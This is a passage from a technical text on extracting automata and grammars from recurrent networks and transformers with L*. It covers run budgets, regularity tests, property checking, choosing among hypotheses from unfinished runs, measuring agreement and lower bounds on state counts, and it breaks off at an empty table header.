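2. Otherwise, decide how many states are still useful to a reader or a checking program. Estimate the number of queries from the table formula and time a few thousand of them on the network. At 5,000 queries per second, the 695,000 queries for 134 states over 38 letters would take about two minutes and twenty seconds.
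3. Use that number of states as the main limit, and check it while L* repairs the table. Add a limit on membership queries at several times the estimate, since S may hold several prefixes per state. Set a time limit as a last resort, and check it during repairs too.
4. Start with counterexamples of at most ten symbols or so. Raise the limit when the search stops finding any, and use binary search to process the longer ones.
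5. Save every hypothesis and, at intervals, the table. Record the limits, the number of queries, the random seed, the sampling distribution and any threshold that turns the network's output into a decision.
6. If a limit ends the run, double the main limit and continue from the saved table. Compare the old and new hypotheses on the same set of test strings, and stop doubling when the gain in agreement no longer justifies the extra states. For the LSTMs with 50 units, going from 500 to 1,000 seconds added 344 states and raised agreement by two percentage points.
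7. If the search for counterexamples is random, repeat the whole run with several seeds before relying on any single automaton.

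## Telling structured growth from noise and choosing what to extract instead

Examining the hypotheses L* has already produced, before raising a limit, can help distinguish structured growth from noise. If the hypotheses grow by repeating the same step, the network probably follows a rule that a grammar or a counter can express in a few lines. If every refinement looks different, extracting a full model may not be feasible, and a narrower question is more likely to get a useful answer.

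### Signs in a growing run

The easiest sign to record is the number of states that each counterexample adds, which settles at two for aⁿbⁿ. Large and uneven increases, such as the bracket network's jump from 26 states to 47, suggest that L* is reproducing exceptions. But a long counterexample can cause a jump even when the rule is simple. *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Yellin and Weiss, 2021) trained networks on languages similar to aⁿbⁿ and balanced brackets, and in one run a very large counterexample added almost 30 states at once. The language of words written twice also needs many new states for each added symbol, although its rule is short. The count is uninformative with Kearns and Vazirani's learner, which always adds one state per round.

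The counterexamples may also form a series, such as aabb, aaabbb and aaaabbbb. The network should then accept ten a's followed by ten b's, and reject the string with one b more or one fewer. Testing this takes three membership queries, far fewer than another round of L*. If such predictions hold well beyond the strings in the table, the rule is probably real. However, a series can come from the search instead of the network. For example, a sampler that draws strings from the network's own probabilities mostly returns well-nested brackets. Conversely, a random sampler may return counterexamples to a simple rule in no obvious order.

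Comparing each hypothesis with the previous one shows which states are new. In structured growth, the new states copy a fragment that L* added earlier. Yellin and Weiss found that fragments caused by noise rarely repeat. In their run on aⁿbⁿ, L* produced 18 hypotheses and inserted the same fragment 16 times. But a fragment that repeats only a few times can still reflect a rule. For round brackets mixed with three neutral letters, nine hypotheses yielded six different fragments, and the one that mattered appeared only twice.

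Sometimes L* finds a small DFA that is correct up to the length of the training strings, and all later counterexamples are longer. The network has then probably learned a small regular language that it extrapolates badly, and a cover automaton for the training lengths is the natural thing to extract. This conclusion requires a thorough search of the short strings. Strings can also be unfamiliar for reasons other than length. For example, the email network misclassifies 25.net, which has six symbols, fewer than any valid address. If the DFA keeps growing on counterexamples within the training lengths, that does not necessarily indicate noise, as Weiss and colleagues' run on aⁿbⁿ shows.

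Training a second network on the same data provides a further check. Yellin and Weiss propose extracting from several networks, possibly with different architectures, and keeping the rules that appear in a significant number of runs. This would remove errors specific to one network, so it is more useful for finding the rule behind the training data than for auditing a particular network.

### Testing for regularity at two resolutions

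The signs above use only the network's answers. Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, looked at the hidden states instead. They trained seven networks, each with two hidden units and 17 adjustable numbers, on small sets of example strings for the seven Tomita grammars. Their procedure builds a series of finite machines:

1. Divide the hidden states that the network can reach into an accepting and a rejecting region.
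2. Split each region so that two points stay together only if each symbol sends both to the same region.
3. Make each region a state. Draw an arrow for a symbol from one region to another if the symbol sends any point of the first into the second.
4. If each state has only one arrow per symbol, stop. Otherwise, return to step 2.

For example, the fourth Tomita language consists of the strings without three 0s in a row. The first split of the accepting region separates out the points that another 0 would send to the rejecting region. These points correspond to prefixes ending in 00. The next split separates prefixes ending in a single 0 from the rest. Each symbol now sends all the points in a region to the same region, so the procedure stops with four states.

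Blair and Pollack prove that any machine passing the test in step 4 gives the same answers as the network on every string. If the language is not regular, the machines grow forever.

A program cannot carry out these splits exactly, so Blair and Pollack round the hidden states to a lattice of points. The lattice is finite, so the procedure always stops, even for a non-regular language. They therefore run it on two lattices, of 200 × 200 and 500 × 500 points, and compare the sizes of the largest machines. Equal sizes suggest a regular language, and vastly different sizes suggest a non-regular one. An epoch in the table is one pass through the training data.

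| Network | Epochs of training | States at 200 × 200 | States at 500 × 500 | States in Tomita's DFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | 200 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| N2 | 600 | 341 | 881 | 3 |
| N3 | 400 | 272 | 808 | 5 |
| N4 | 200 | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 |
| N4 | 400 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| N5 | 800 | 21 | 7 | 4 |
| N6 | 200 | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 |
| N6 | 600 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| N7 | 600 | 264 | 806 | 5 |

N4 and N6 became regular during training, while N2, N3 and N7 were still non-regular after 10,000 epochs. After 371 epochs, N4 classified all its training strings correctly, but the finer lattice gave a machine with up to 2,564 states. One epoch later, the weights had moved by only 0.004, and the procedure ended with Tomita's four-state DFA. Growth during extraction can therefore depend on exactly when training stopped.

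N5 is less clear. Its machine shrank from 21 states to seven, so Blair and Pollack conclude that it is regular but needs a high resolution. A third, finer lattice would show whether the size stays at seven.

They suggest that a small network can fit a few examples more easily with a non-regular language than with the smallest DFA, and that fuller training sets might prevent this. The machines extracted from a non-regular network are still informative. For example, early machines in the series for N2 show that it rejects every string ending in 1 or in 110 and accepts 10, 1010, 101010 and so on.

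Blair and Pollack describe the results as strong empirical evidence, not a formal proof, and do not claim that the method is efficient for larger networks. With 100 hidden units, a lattice with 200 points per unit would have about 10²³⁰ points.

The same idea works without access to the hidden states. After i rounds of splitting, two points are in the same region exactly when the network gives the same outputs after every suffix of up to i symbols. So one can fix a set of prefixes, compute their rows for all suffixes up to a given length, and count the distinct rows as that length increases.

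A table with all 2,047 binary prefixes of up to ten symbols and all 511 suffixes of up to eight requires the network's answers to 524,287 different strings. For the language where the number of 1s is a multiple of three, the table has three different rows, and longer suffixes add none. For aⁿbⁿ it has 17, and each one-symbol increase in the maximum suffix length added two. For the parity rule with random exceptions on 1 per cent of strings, only about 12 prefixes have a row without an exception, and the table has about 2,000 different rows.

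Slow, regular growth in the number of rows therefore suggests a counter. Rapid growth is ambiguous because the language of words written twice also gives at least 256 different rows in this test.

### Turning repeated fragments into a grammar

When the hypotheses grow in a structured way, Yellin and Weiss use the whole series rather than choosing one DFA. They look for the rule that turns each DFA into the next and express it as a context-free grammar, a set of replacement rules that can nest one part of a string inside another to any depth.

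They call the repeated fragment a pattern. It is a small automaton with one entry state and one exit state, which may be the same state. Two patterns can join to form a larger one, and later insertions attach at the state where the two meet. For example, an opening and a closing bracket form a loop, and further brackets can attach at the state between them.

Suppose the language consists of correctly nested round and square brackets, and L* proposes the six hypotheses below. In each, state 0 is the start state and the only accepting state. The table omits the rejecting sink.

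| Hypothesis | New transitions | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( from 0 to 1, ) from 1 to 0 | can stand at the outermost level |
| 2 | [ from 0 to 2, ] from 2 to 0 | [] can stand at the outermost level |
| 3 | [ from 1 to 3, ] from 3 to 1 | [] can stand inside |
| 4 | ( from 2 to 4, ) from 4 to 2 | can stand inside [] |
| 5 | ( from 1 to 5, ) from 5 to 1 | can stand inside |
| 6 | [ from 2 to 6, ] from 6 to 2 | [] can stand inside [] |

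The algorithm finds each rule by following the same strings through two successive hypotheses and marking the states that exist only in the later one. In the third hypothesis, state 3 is new. The path through it leaves state 1 and returns there, so the new pattern is a loop. State 1 is the middle of the earlier loop, so the rule is that [] can appear inside the earlier pattern.

The sixth hypothesis accepts brackets nested up to two deep, but the rules have no depth limit. After removing redundant symbols, they become the grammar

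S → ε | SS | (S) | [S]

where each S can be replaced by any of the four alternatives. For example, S becomes SS, then (S)(S), then ([S])(S), and finally ([])() when the remaining S's become ε. The automatic conversion gives a longer grammar, with 12 rules and 10 auxiliary symbols. A DFA for the same brackets nested up to ten deep needs 2,047 states and a sink.

Yellin and Weiss prove that their algorithm recovers the rules if a minimal set of them generates the series exactly. Hypotheses from a real network rarely meet this condition, so the algorithm counts how often each pattern appears as a new insertion and discards patterns that appear only once. In the example, [] appears as an insertion three times and the other pattern twice, since the first hypothesis does not count, so both remain. The first few hypotheses are often completely wrong, so the algorithm takes the rules for the outermost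 level from the last hypothesis.

For each of 15 languages, they trained a small LSTM with two layers of ten units on 10,000 strings. They limited each extraction to 1,000 seconds and compared the resulting grammar by hand with the one that generated the training strings. "Partly correct" means one or two rules were missing or wrong.

| Type of language | Tested | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
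|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some number of X's, then as many Y's | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Nested brackets or longer delimiters | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Variations on nested brackets | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Three of the four failures involved fragments with alternatives made of different symbols, such as "ab or cd". L* added the alternatives in separate rounds, and the algorithm could not combine them into one rule. In the fourth, the language allowed an optional d, but the hypotheses required a single d between every pair of delimiters. Noisy patterns also left the brackets unbalanced.

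The partly correct case, with three types of brackets, shows how hard it is to set the threshold for noise. One wrong pattern appeared twice and produced a wrong rule. Requiring three appearances removed it, but would also have discarded the only useful pattern for round brackets with neutral letters, because that pattern also appeared twice.

Some extractions ended too early because the search found no counterexample, especially when every pattern was several symbols long. Yellin and Weiss then split the network's hidden space more finely or sampled strings from the network. The sampled strings could be very long, and each might add several patterns at once, making the rules harder to separate.

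The method assumes that the hypotheses grow through repeated insertion. Pattern rules cannot express some context-free languages, such as palindromes with a marked centre.

A correct grammar in these experiments also may not describe the network correctly. Yellin and Weiss want the grammar to extend the rule to depths where the network becomes unreliable, so that the grammar can help classify deeper strings. Someone studying the network can test how well the grammar describes it by generating deeper and deeper strings from the grammar, along with near misses, and finding where the network's answers differ from the grammar's.

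### Learning a richer model directly

One can instead extract a model that, unlike a DFA, has its own memory for nesting or counting. A suitable model can be finite even though the language is not regular, and L*'s termination argument applies again, but the teacher usually has to provide more information.

In *Extracting Context-Free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Barbot, Bollig and colleagues (2021) learn visibly pushdown grammars, which apply when each symbol has a fixed role of opening a level of nesting, closing one, or leaving the level unchanged. If these roles are known, a program can convert every correctly nested string into a tree. Each opening symbol has two branches, one for its contents and one for the matching closing symbol and everything after it.

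The learner then looks for a tree automaton, a finite-state machine that works from the leaves to the root. Because the tree shows which brackets match, the automaton doesn't have to remember how many are open, and two states are enough for balanced brackets of any depth. Barbot and colleagues use an existing extension of L* to trees and search for counterexamples with both random sampling and A* search. A* search explores the most promising strings first, and here it uses the network's hidden states.

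The method assumes that the roles are known and that they determine the nesting. Palindromes violate this assumption, as Bollig and Khmelnitsky (2021), who co-wrote the paper, note in a comment on it. The same letter may belong to either half of a palindrome, so its role is not fixed.

The method also assumes that the network rejects incorrectly nested strings. Da Silva and Yovine point out that it answers "no" for such strings without querying the network. In 2026 they replaced the A* search with random sampling of trees, so that the method needs only the network's decisions. They also added queries for the strings it had ignored.

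They tested this on a transformer, a non-recurrent network, trained on balanced brackets. The original rule for membership queries produced a two-state automaton and exactly the right grammar after 136 queries. But when da Silva and Yovine checked 78 unbalanced strings from that run, the transformer accepted 33. When they let the learner use these answers, the automaton grew to 53 states, and the transformer accepted 9,535 of 12,001 queries for unbalanced strings. This is not an error rate, because the queries are not a random sample, but any one of the accepted strings proves that the two-state automaton does not describe the whole network.

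A one-counter automaton, a machine with a single counter, is enough to recognize a language such as aⁿbⁿ. *Learning Realtime One-Counter Automata* (Bruyère, Pérez and Staquet, 2021) extends L* to deterministic one-counter automata that take one step per symbol. Besides membership and equivalence queries, the learner uses queries for the counter's value after a given string and for whether a hypothesis is partially equivalent to the target.

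Mathew, Penelle and Sreejith (2024), in *Learning Real-Time One-Counter Automata Using Polynomially Many Queries*, present a later method that needs only polynomially many queries. They report that earlier methods had to observe the machine at exponentially large counter values. Their method finds the smallest machine whose counter always matches the target's. This problem is computationally hard, so they use a SAT solver, a program that searches for solutions to logical constraints. They tested the method on randomly generated automata.

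*Learning Deterministic One-Counter Automata in Polynomial Time* (2025) presents a polynomial-time method. *Scalable Learning of One-Counter Automata via State-Merging Algorithms* (2025) describes a learner that merges states, but its teacher must still report counter values. The equivalence test also compares the counters, because testing only whether two machines accept the same strings would be impractically slow.

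A recurrent network does not output a counter value, so these methods require another assumption. If each symbol always changes the count by the same amount, such as +1 for a and −1 for b, a program can calculate the value from the string. Otherwise, someone must identify a part of the network that acts as the counter. An LSTM's cell might serve, but its value can drift, so the teacher would have to round it, and the teacher's answers would eventually become inconsistent.

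### Asking only about violations

If growth looks irregular, none of these models may be small. It may still be possible to check whether the network violates a particular requirement. Mayr, Yovine and Visca (2021), in *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*, do this by learning an automaton for the violating strings alone:

1. State the requirement as a test that any string either passes or fails.
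2. Answer "yes" to a membership query only if the network accepts the string and the string fails the test.
3. Run Bounded-L* with these answers, using random strings for equivalence queries.
4. Return the automaton and any violating strings.

The requirement does not have to be regular, because the algorithm only needs to test individual strings. Each 1 in the table marks a string that L* queried and that is a real violation. If a hypothesis accepts any string, the table contains at least one 1, so the network violates the requirement. The automaton may also accept strings that are not violations, so each additional example needs its own check.

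One of their networks classified logs from a distributed file system as normal or anomalous. It was required to flag every log containing any of 13 message types that never occurred in the normal training logs. On 33,600 test logs, the network never classified an anomalous log as normal. But all ten runs of the property check found logs that violated the requirement, taking a few seconds on average to find the first. A seven-state automaton showed that the network could miss one of these messages when it was among the first two in the log.

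Learning the full set of violating strings can take longer than extracting a DFA for the whole network, because those strings can themselves form a complicated language. In one set of runs on a network trained on an online shop, learning the violations took an average of 175 seconds, compared with 36 seconds for extracting the DFA. However, the first violation appeared after about four seconds.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues use the requirement to guide L* instead. Their method needs the requirement as a DFA, and each hypothesis describes the network, as in ordinary L*. A program first checks whether the hypothesis accepts a string that the requirement forbids. If so, it runs the network on that string. If the network also accepts it, the run ends with a verified violation. Otherwise, L* uses the string as a counterexample to improve the hypothesis. When the hypothesis satisfies the requirement,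 the program draws random strings, looking for one that the network accepts and the hypothesis rejects. If it finds one, L* continues. Otherwise, the program reports that the network satisfies the requirement.

They tested 138 requirements on 30 networks, with a limit of ten minutes per run.

| Method | Requirements with a violation found | Average time | Average membership queries |
|---|---|---|---|
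| Random testing | 122 | 92 s | 286,063 |
| Extract a DFA, then check it | 30 | 444 s | 3,701,916 |
| Check each hypothesis during extraction | 109 | 21 s | 28,318 |

The final automata averaged 26 states when the requirement guided the extraction and 319 when the program extracted a full DFA first. The violations averaged 11 symbols in length, compared with 111 for those from random testing.

A hypothesis can also show how to turn one violation into many. One network wrongly accepted abcee, and in the hypothesis the first four symbols formed a loop. Khmelnitsky and colleagues repeated abce up to 100 times before the final e, and the network wrongly accepted every resulting string. In 81 of the 109 cases, they found loops that each produced more than 20 violations.

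If a check finds no violation, the result is much weaker. In Mayr and colleagues' method, an empty automaton means that, with confidence 1 − δ, violations have probability at most α under the sampling distribution. For example, they checked whether a network that recognises the TATA-box, a DNA feature, accepts only sequences in which A and T outnumber C and G within a certain six-letter window. Every attempt to extract a DFA for the whole network timed out, but the property check returned an empty automaton. With α = δ = 0.0001, the check used about 106,000 random strings and took 14.5 minutes. Its result still allows up to one violation per 10,000 strings from that distribution.

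If no query finds a violation, learning adds almost no evidence that none exist. The table contains only 0s, the first hypothesis rejects every string, and the only evidence is a few short queries and one random sample. The email network could easily pass such a test for the requirement that every accepted string contain an @, since random sampling never found the counterexample 25.net. A sampler that produces strings close to valid addresses would make the test more informative.

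An empty answer also doesn't rule out strings that the network wrongly rejects, because a network that rejects everything satisfies any requirement of this form. To look for wrong rejections, one can reverse the check and search for strings that the network should accept but does not.

In experiments by Khmelnitsky and colleagues, random testing found violations of 122 requirements. The guided method missed a violation in at least 13 cases, where it either reached the time limit or wrongly reported that the network satisfied the requirement.

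## Choosing and reporting the automaton from an unfinished run

When a run uses up its budget, L* has usually proposed several DFAs, and the last one is not always the best. The choice depends on whether the user wants to audit the network, predict its answers or describe the rule it has learned. The chosen DFA's agreement with the network means little unless the report also describes the test strings and gives the score of a DFA that answers every string the same way.

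### What is left when the budget runs out

When the run stops, the last complete hypothesis is a DFA that classifies every string, as are any earlier hypotheses the program saved. The observation table may not yet be closed and consistent, in which case it does not define a DFA.

A program can still build an automaton from unfinished data. Garat and colleagues complete their partial automaton by sending unmatched transitions to a rejecting sink. *PDFA Distillation with Error Bound Guarantees* (Baumgartner and Verwer, 2024) uses a different rule for probabilistic automata, which give each string a probability instead of a yes or no. Its learner normally merges two states only if the resulting error stays within a chosen tolerance. When the number of states reaches a cap, the learner merges each leftover state into the closest permanent one, whatever the error. This completes the automaton,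 but its error is no longer guaranteed to stay within the tolerance.

What L* was doing when it reached the limit also matters. If it was repairing the table, the teacher had already found a string that refuted the last complete hypothesis. If the teacher was still searching for a counterexample, the last hypothesis has no known error.

### Which hypothesis to return

The last hypothesis suits an audit. In the original L*, it agrees with the network on every counterexample except possibly the final one, so it reproduces more of the network's known mistakes than any earlier hypothesis. Weiss and colleagues return it whenever a run reaches a limit.

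However, more states do not guarantee a better match. Baumgartner and Verwer used four tolerances to extract automata from a network trained on a supercomputer's logs. The table compares the probabilities that the network and each automaton assigned to the test strings.

| Tolerance | States | Largest error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 16 | 0.0030 | 8.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 165 | 0.0030 | 8.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
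| 10⁻⁷ | 918 | 0.0006 | 0.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 3,500 (capped) | 0.0030 | 8.9 × 10⁻⁸ |

The capped automaton was no better than the one with 16 states. Baumgartner and Verwer trace the problem to a wrong merge that their search for counterexamples missed. The merge affected a sequence of one log message repeated ten times, which is common in the test data. The results come from four separate runs, so they don't show how agreement changes within a single run.

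The hypothesis with the highest agreement on held-out strings suits a user who wants to predict the network's answers, perhaps to replace the network with something faster. Hong and colleagues build this choice into one of their learners. It changes an automaton at random, keeps each change that improves the automaton's score on a set of labelled samples, and, when time runs out, returns the best automaton it has found.

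The winning hypothesis's score overstates its agreement with the network, because it won partly by luck on the test strings. Suppose ten hypotheses each agree with the network on exactly 95 per cent of strings, with independent errors. On a test set of 200 strings, the best of the ten will score 97.2 per cent on average. The user therefore needs a second test set, not used in the choice, to measure the winner's agreement. Strings from the observation table cannot be used to choose a hypothesis or to measure its agreement, since L* built the hypotheses to fit them.

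The last hypothesis before growth turned irregular suits a user who wants to know the rule. In the run on three kinds of brackets, that hypothesis has 26 states and the next has 47. The user should decide what counts as irregular before looking at any test scores, because otherwise this choice is also made using the test set.

### Measuring agreement

A single agreement percentage can hide where a DFA fails. The hypothesis for aⁿbⁿ with a cap of 20 makes its first error at length 42, on one string out of more than four trillion, so its agreement on uniform samples is almost perfect. But that string is the only one of length 42 in the language, so agreement on accepted strings falls from 100 per cent at length 40 to zero at length 42. This drop is visible only if agreement is measured separately for each length, and separately for strings the network accepts and strings it rejects.

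*Probably Approximately Correct Automata Extraction from Neural Networks* (Zuurmond, 2024) shows a similar drop for an LSTM trained on palindromes. The test set had up to 100 palindromes and 100 other strings of each length. The extracted DFAs were mostly right on short strings, but their accuracy fell between lengths 9 and 20, and they rejected most longer strings. Running L* for more than 50 seconds hardly helped, and accuracy still began to fall at about length 11.

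The two kinds of error, wrongly accepting a string and wrongly rejecting one, can also have different causes. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* reports them separately. For the second Tomita language, the automaton disagreed with its network on 24.9 per cent of strings, always by rejecting a string that the network accepted. For the seventh, the automaton wrongly accepted 16.1 per cent of strings and wrongly rejected only 2.1 per cent. A user who relies on the automaton to warn of strings the network accepts would be worse off with the first automaton.

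Agreement also needs a baseline. Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud's *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning* reports a 13-state DFA from an LSTM run that reached its time limit. The DFA agreed with the LSTM on 94 per cent of strings. Its precision was 0.94, but its F1 score, which combines precision with recall, was only 0.19. Together, these two scores imply that the DFA accepted only about 11 per cent of the strings that the LSTM accepted. The LSTM accepted about 7 per cent of all the test strings, so a DFA that rejected everything would have agreed with it on about 93 per cent.

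### What a test without disagreements proves

Suppose a DFA and a network agree on all of n strings drawn independently from some distribution. If they disagree on a share r of that distribution, the chance of this result is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives the largest r that the test leaves plausible at 95 per cent confidence:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For n = 1,000 this is 0.3 per cent. With three disagreements among the 1,000 strings, the upper bound rises to about 0.8 per cent.

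The bound assumes that the user chose the DFA before drawing the strings. If the user picked the best of ten DFAs on the same 1,000 strings, a safe correction is to divide 0.05 by ten, which raises the bound to 0.53 per cent. The bound also holds only for the distribution that supplied the strings, as do the earlier guarantees for random sampling.

Hong and colleagues derive the same formula for a different property, whether a small change to an input can change the automaton's output. They also compute separate bounds for accepted and rejected inputs, allotting half the failure probability to each bound, and this works for agreement too. Suppose the network accepts 10 of the 1,000 strings and rejects 990, again with no disagreements. At 95 per cent joint confidence, the DFA could still be wrong on up to 0.37 per cent of the strings the network rejects and 31 per cent of those it accepts.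 With 500 strings of each kind, both bounds would be 0.74 per cent.

### A 118-state automaton that agreed with its network

In the supplement to their 2018 paper, Weiss and colleagues describe an unfinished run on an LSTM with two layers of 100 units. The alphabet was the letters a to z and the digits 1 to 5. A string belongs to the training language if removing its letters leaves one or more 1s, then one or more 2s, and so on up to 5, as in a1b12x345. The network classified all 20,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly.

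After two counterexamples and 9.5 seconds, L* proposed a DFA for exactly this language, which needs seven states including a sink. The teacher then searched for 85 seconds before finding aca11, which the network wrongly accepts. It then found 12 more counterexamples, each in under six seconds. These 13 all consist of two to four letters followed by 11. The network wrongly accepts five of them and correctly rejects the other eight, which the hypotheses accepted.

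After 400 seconds the run ended with a DFA of 118 states. It agreed with the network on the whole training set and on over 99.9 per cent of sampled strings at every length tested. The seven-state DFA does about as well, so these figures are not strong support for the larger automaton. The network made no errors on the training set, so the seven-state DFA also agrees with it there. Weiss and colleagues report that each of their networks correctly classified at least 99.9 per cent of uniformly sampled strings at lengths up to 28, so the seven-state DFA agrees with the network on at least that share.

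A DFA that rejects everything would also do well on uniform samples. Only about one in 8,000 strings of length 28 over these 31 symbols belongs to the language, so a sample of 1,000 has an 88 per cent chance of containing none. The share of strings in the language is at most 0.015 per cent at every length.

| DFA | Agreement on training strings, half of them accepted | Agreement on uniform strings |
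|---|---|---|
| 118 states | 100% | Over 99.9% |
| Seven states, the training language | 100% | At least 99.9%, up to length 28 |
| Rejects everything | 50% | About 99.9%, up to length 28 |

Testing on the training strings reveals the constant answer, but neither sample shows what difference the extra 111 states make. Measuring that requires test strings like the counterexamples. There are 475,228 strings of two to four letters followed by 11, few enough to run every one through the network and both DFAs.

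The email run, with the same method and time limit, ended with a DFA of similar size, 134 states, that was close to random on its training set. This is possibly because L* had found the whole counting rule in the earlier run before any of the network's mistakes came up as counterexamples, while in the email run the third counterexample, 25.net, was already a mistake. Size is a poor guide to a DFA's accuracy here. A third run, on simple lists of symbols in square brackets, also reached the 400-second limit, but its 441-state DFA agreed with its network on every training and sampled string.

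Zuurmond trained an LSTM on a similar language of letters and digits but searched for counterexamples with random strings. Over 200 runs, L* returned a DFA for the exact training language 119 times and captured at least one of the network's mistakes in only five runs. An unfinished run with a better search can therefore capture more of a network's mistakes than a finished run with a weaker search.

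### What to report

The table below lists what a reader needs to judge an unfinished automaton. The right-hand column gives these details for the 118-state run, as far as Weiss and colleagues report them.

| Item | The 118-state run |
|---|---|
| Reason for stopping | Time limit |
| Budgets | 400 seconds; no other limit mentioned |
| Search for counterexamples | Abstraction, with an initial division into up to 1,024 regions; 12345 supplied in advance |
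| Rule for choosing the DFA | Last hypothesis |
| States after each round | Seven after the second counterexample, 118 at the end; the rest not reported |
| Counterexamples and search times | 15 in all, including 12345; 512345 took 8.2 s, aca11 took 85.4 s, and the others 0.5 to 5.7 s |
| Longest string in the table | Not reported |
| Agreement on training-like strings | 100% of 20,000, so 100% for accepted and rejected strings alike |
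| Agreement on uniform strings | Over 99.9% at each length; lengths, sample sizes and separate figures for accepted strings not reported |
| Constant answer as baseline | Not reported; 50% on training strings and about 99.9% on uniform ones, from the calculation above |
| Last counterexample resolved? | Not reported; the last was eipn11 |

The missing answer in the last row makes the 118-state DFA harder to judge. The search times add up to about 120 seconds, so L* and the teacher spent the other 280 seconds on something else. If L* was repairing the table after eipn11, the DFA gets that string wrong. If the teacher was looking for another counterexample, it may have searched for a long time without finding one, which would count in the DFA's favour.

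The longest string in the table shows how far beyond the training lengths L* relied on the network's answers. The number of states after each round lets a reader check whether growth followed a regular pattern and choose a different hypothesis. Publishing all the saved hypotheses would be better, since a DFA with a few hundred states takes little space.

### How recent papers report unfinished runs

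Recent papers usually state the limits they set on extraction runs, but it is often hard to tell which runs reached those limits and what L* was doing when they did.

Wickramasinghe and colleagues come closest to solving this. They extracted DFAs from 27 LSTMs and 27 GRUs with a limit of ten seconds, and reported the total time and the time of the last event in each run. Eighteen of the LSTM runs reached the limit, but 16 of those still produced a DFA with a reported accuracy of 1.00. In many of these 16, nothing had changed for several seconds because the teacher was still checking strings. In the two inaccurate runs, the last event came less than a quarter of a second before the limit. One of them produced a 28-state DFA that agreed with its network on 68 per cent of strings. The network was trained on the language of binary strings whose fifth symbol from the end is 1, which needs a DFA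 with 32 states, so more time might have helped.

The tables do not show whether the last event was a counterexample or a further division of the hidden space. They also do not list the counterexamples or the number of states in each round. The accuracy figures cover every string up to a fixed length, which removes sampling error, but they are rounded to two decimals. For a binary alphabet and lengths up to 15, a score of 1.00 could still include more than 300 disagreements.

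Zuurmond's thesis shows that the error tolerance alone can determine whether a run finishes. With an allowed error of 1 per cent, extraction from the palindrome network ended after 96 equivalence queries, because 6,954 random strings contained no counterexample. With an allowed error of 0.01 per cent, the first query required almost 53,000 strings, and L* was still running after five minutes. The language is not regular in either case. Zuurmond reports accuracy by string length and tests several time limits, but does not report the number of states in the automata from the runs that timed out.

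Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud's *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from RNNs via iterative partitioning and spectral learning* adds to the confusion by using "terminate" both for a run that finds no further counterexample and for one that reaches a time limit. Baumgartner and Verwer say which of their automata hit the cap and explain that the computer's 16 GB of memory was not enough. They do not report how many states the program had to force together, so a reader cannot tell how much of the error comes from the cap.

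Hong and colleagues extract register automata, which can also store and compare numbers, from both transformers and LSTMs. Their equivalence test tolerates some disagreements, so an accepted automaton may have known errors, and its guarantee depends on the settings. They report 0.05 for both the agreement threshold and the margin. Their theorem guarantees agreement of at least the threshold minus the margin, which here is zero. They probably meant a threshold of 0.95. The test would then use 600 strings, allow up to 30 disagreements, and guarantee at least 90 per cent agreement with 95 per cent confidence. Reporting the actual number of disagreements alongside the settings would let readers calculate the bound.

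## What a cut-off run shows about the network

A cut-off run proves a lower bound on the number of states in any DFA that matches the network exactly. It does not prove that the network's language is non-regular or that training went badly, and a small DFA may still agree with the network on most strings.

### A lower bound on the number of states

Every counterexample reflects the network's actual output, because the teacher ran the network on that string before returning it. Anyone with the weights can run it again. A single counterexample can refute a hypothesis or expose an error, but it doesn't show how common the error is.

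If the observation table has n distinct rows, then every DFA that agrees with the network on all the strings in the table has at least n states. The table below holds twelve answers from a network that accepts aⁿbⁿ.

| Prefix | ε | b | bb |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| aa | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| aaa | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a DFA is in the same state after aa as after aaa, reading bb next gives the same result, so it accepts both aabb and aaabb or rejects both. The network accepts aabb and rejects aaabb, so the DFA gets one of them wrong. The suffix b separates a from aa and aaa in the same way, and ε differs from the other three prefixes because it is the only one the network accepts. The four prefixes therefore need four different states.

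This proof uses only the answers, so the table does not have to be closed or consistent, and the rows of one-symbol extensions count too. A table interrupted during a repair can therefore give a higher bound than the number of states in the last hypothesis. For a completed hypothesis, the bound is exact on the strings queried so far, because L* always proposes a minimal DFA consistent with the answers it has received, as Weiss and colleagues point out.

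The bound applies only to DFAs that classify all of those strings correctly. In the earlier example, where the network follows the parity rule except on the string of ten 0s, an exact DFA has 13 states, while a DFA that ignores the exception has two.

### Complexity inside and outside the training range

The bound of four states depends on aaabb, the longest string in the small table. If we delete every cell whose string has more than four symbols, the remaining cells no longer separate aa from aaa, and the bound drops to three. For a network trained on strings of at most four symbols, the fourth state would therefore depend on how the network extrapolates.

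The difference can be much larger. Suppose a network trained on strings of up to 50 symbols follows the parity rule on every string except one hundred 0s. A two-state DFA matches the network on all strings of up to 50 symbols. An exact DFA needs 103 states, and the extra 101 are there only to handle a single string far longer than any in training.

To find out where the complexity lies, one can delete every cell whose string is longer than the longest training string, then look for a set of prefixes in which every two differ in some column where both still have a cell. The size of any such set is a lower bound on the number of states an automaton needs to match the network on strings up to that length. Finding the largest set can be hard, but a program that builds a set one prefix at a time still gives a valid bound.

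For aⁿbⁿ with n capped at 20, the table in the worked run contains strings of up to 62 symbols, but strings of up to 42 symbols are enough to prove that all 42 states are necessary. These strings are shorter than the average training string of the LSTM that learned aⁿbⁿ, so a DFA of this size would reflect the LSTM's behaviour at lengths it had trained on. However, length is only a rough guide, as the email network's mistake on 25.net showed.

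### Three networks that a run cannot tell apart

Suppose one network accepts aⁿbⁿ for every n, a second only for n up to 20, and a third only for n up to one million, and all three reject every other string. In all three runs, the teacher returns the same shortest counterexamples as in the worked run, and the budget runs out when the hypothesis is correct for n up to 15.

| Network accepts aⁿbⁿ for | States in last hypothesis | States in exact DFA | Answer to a²¹b²¹ |
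|---|---|---|---|
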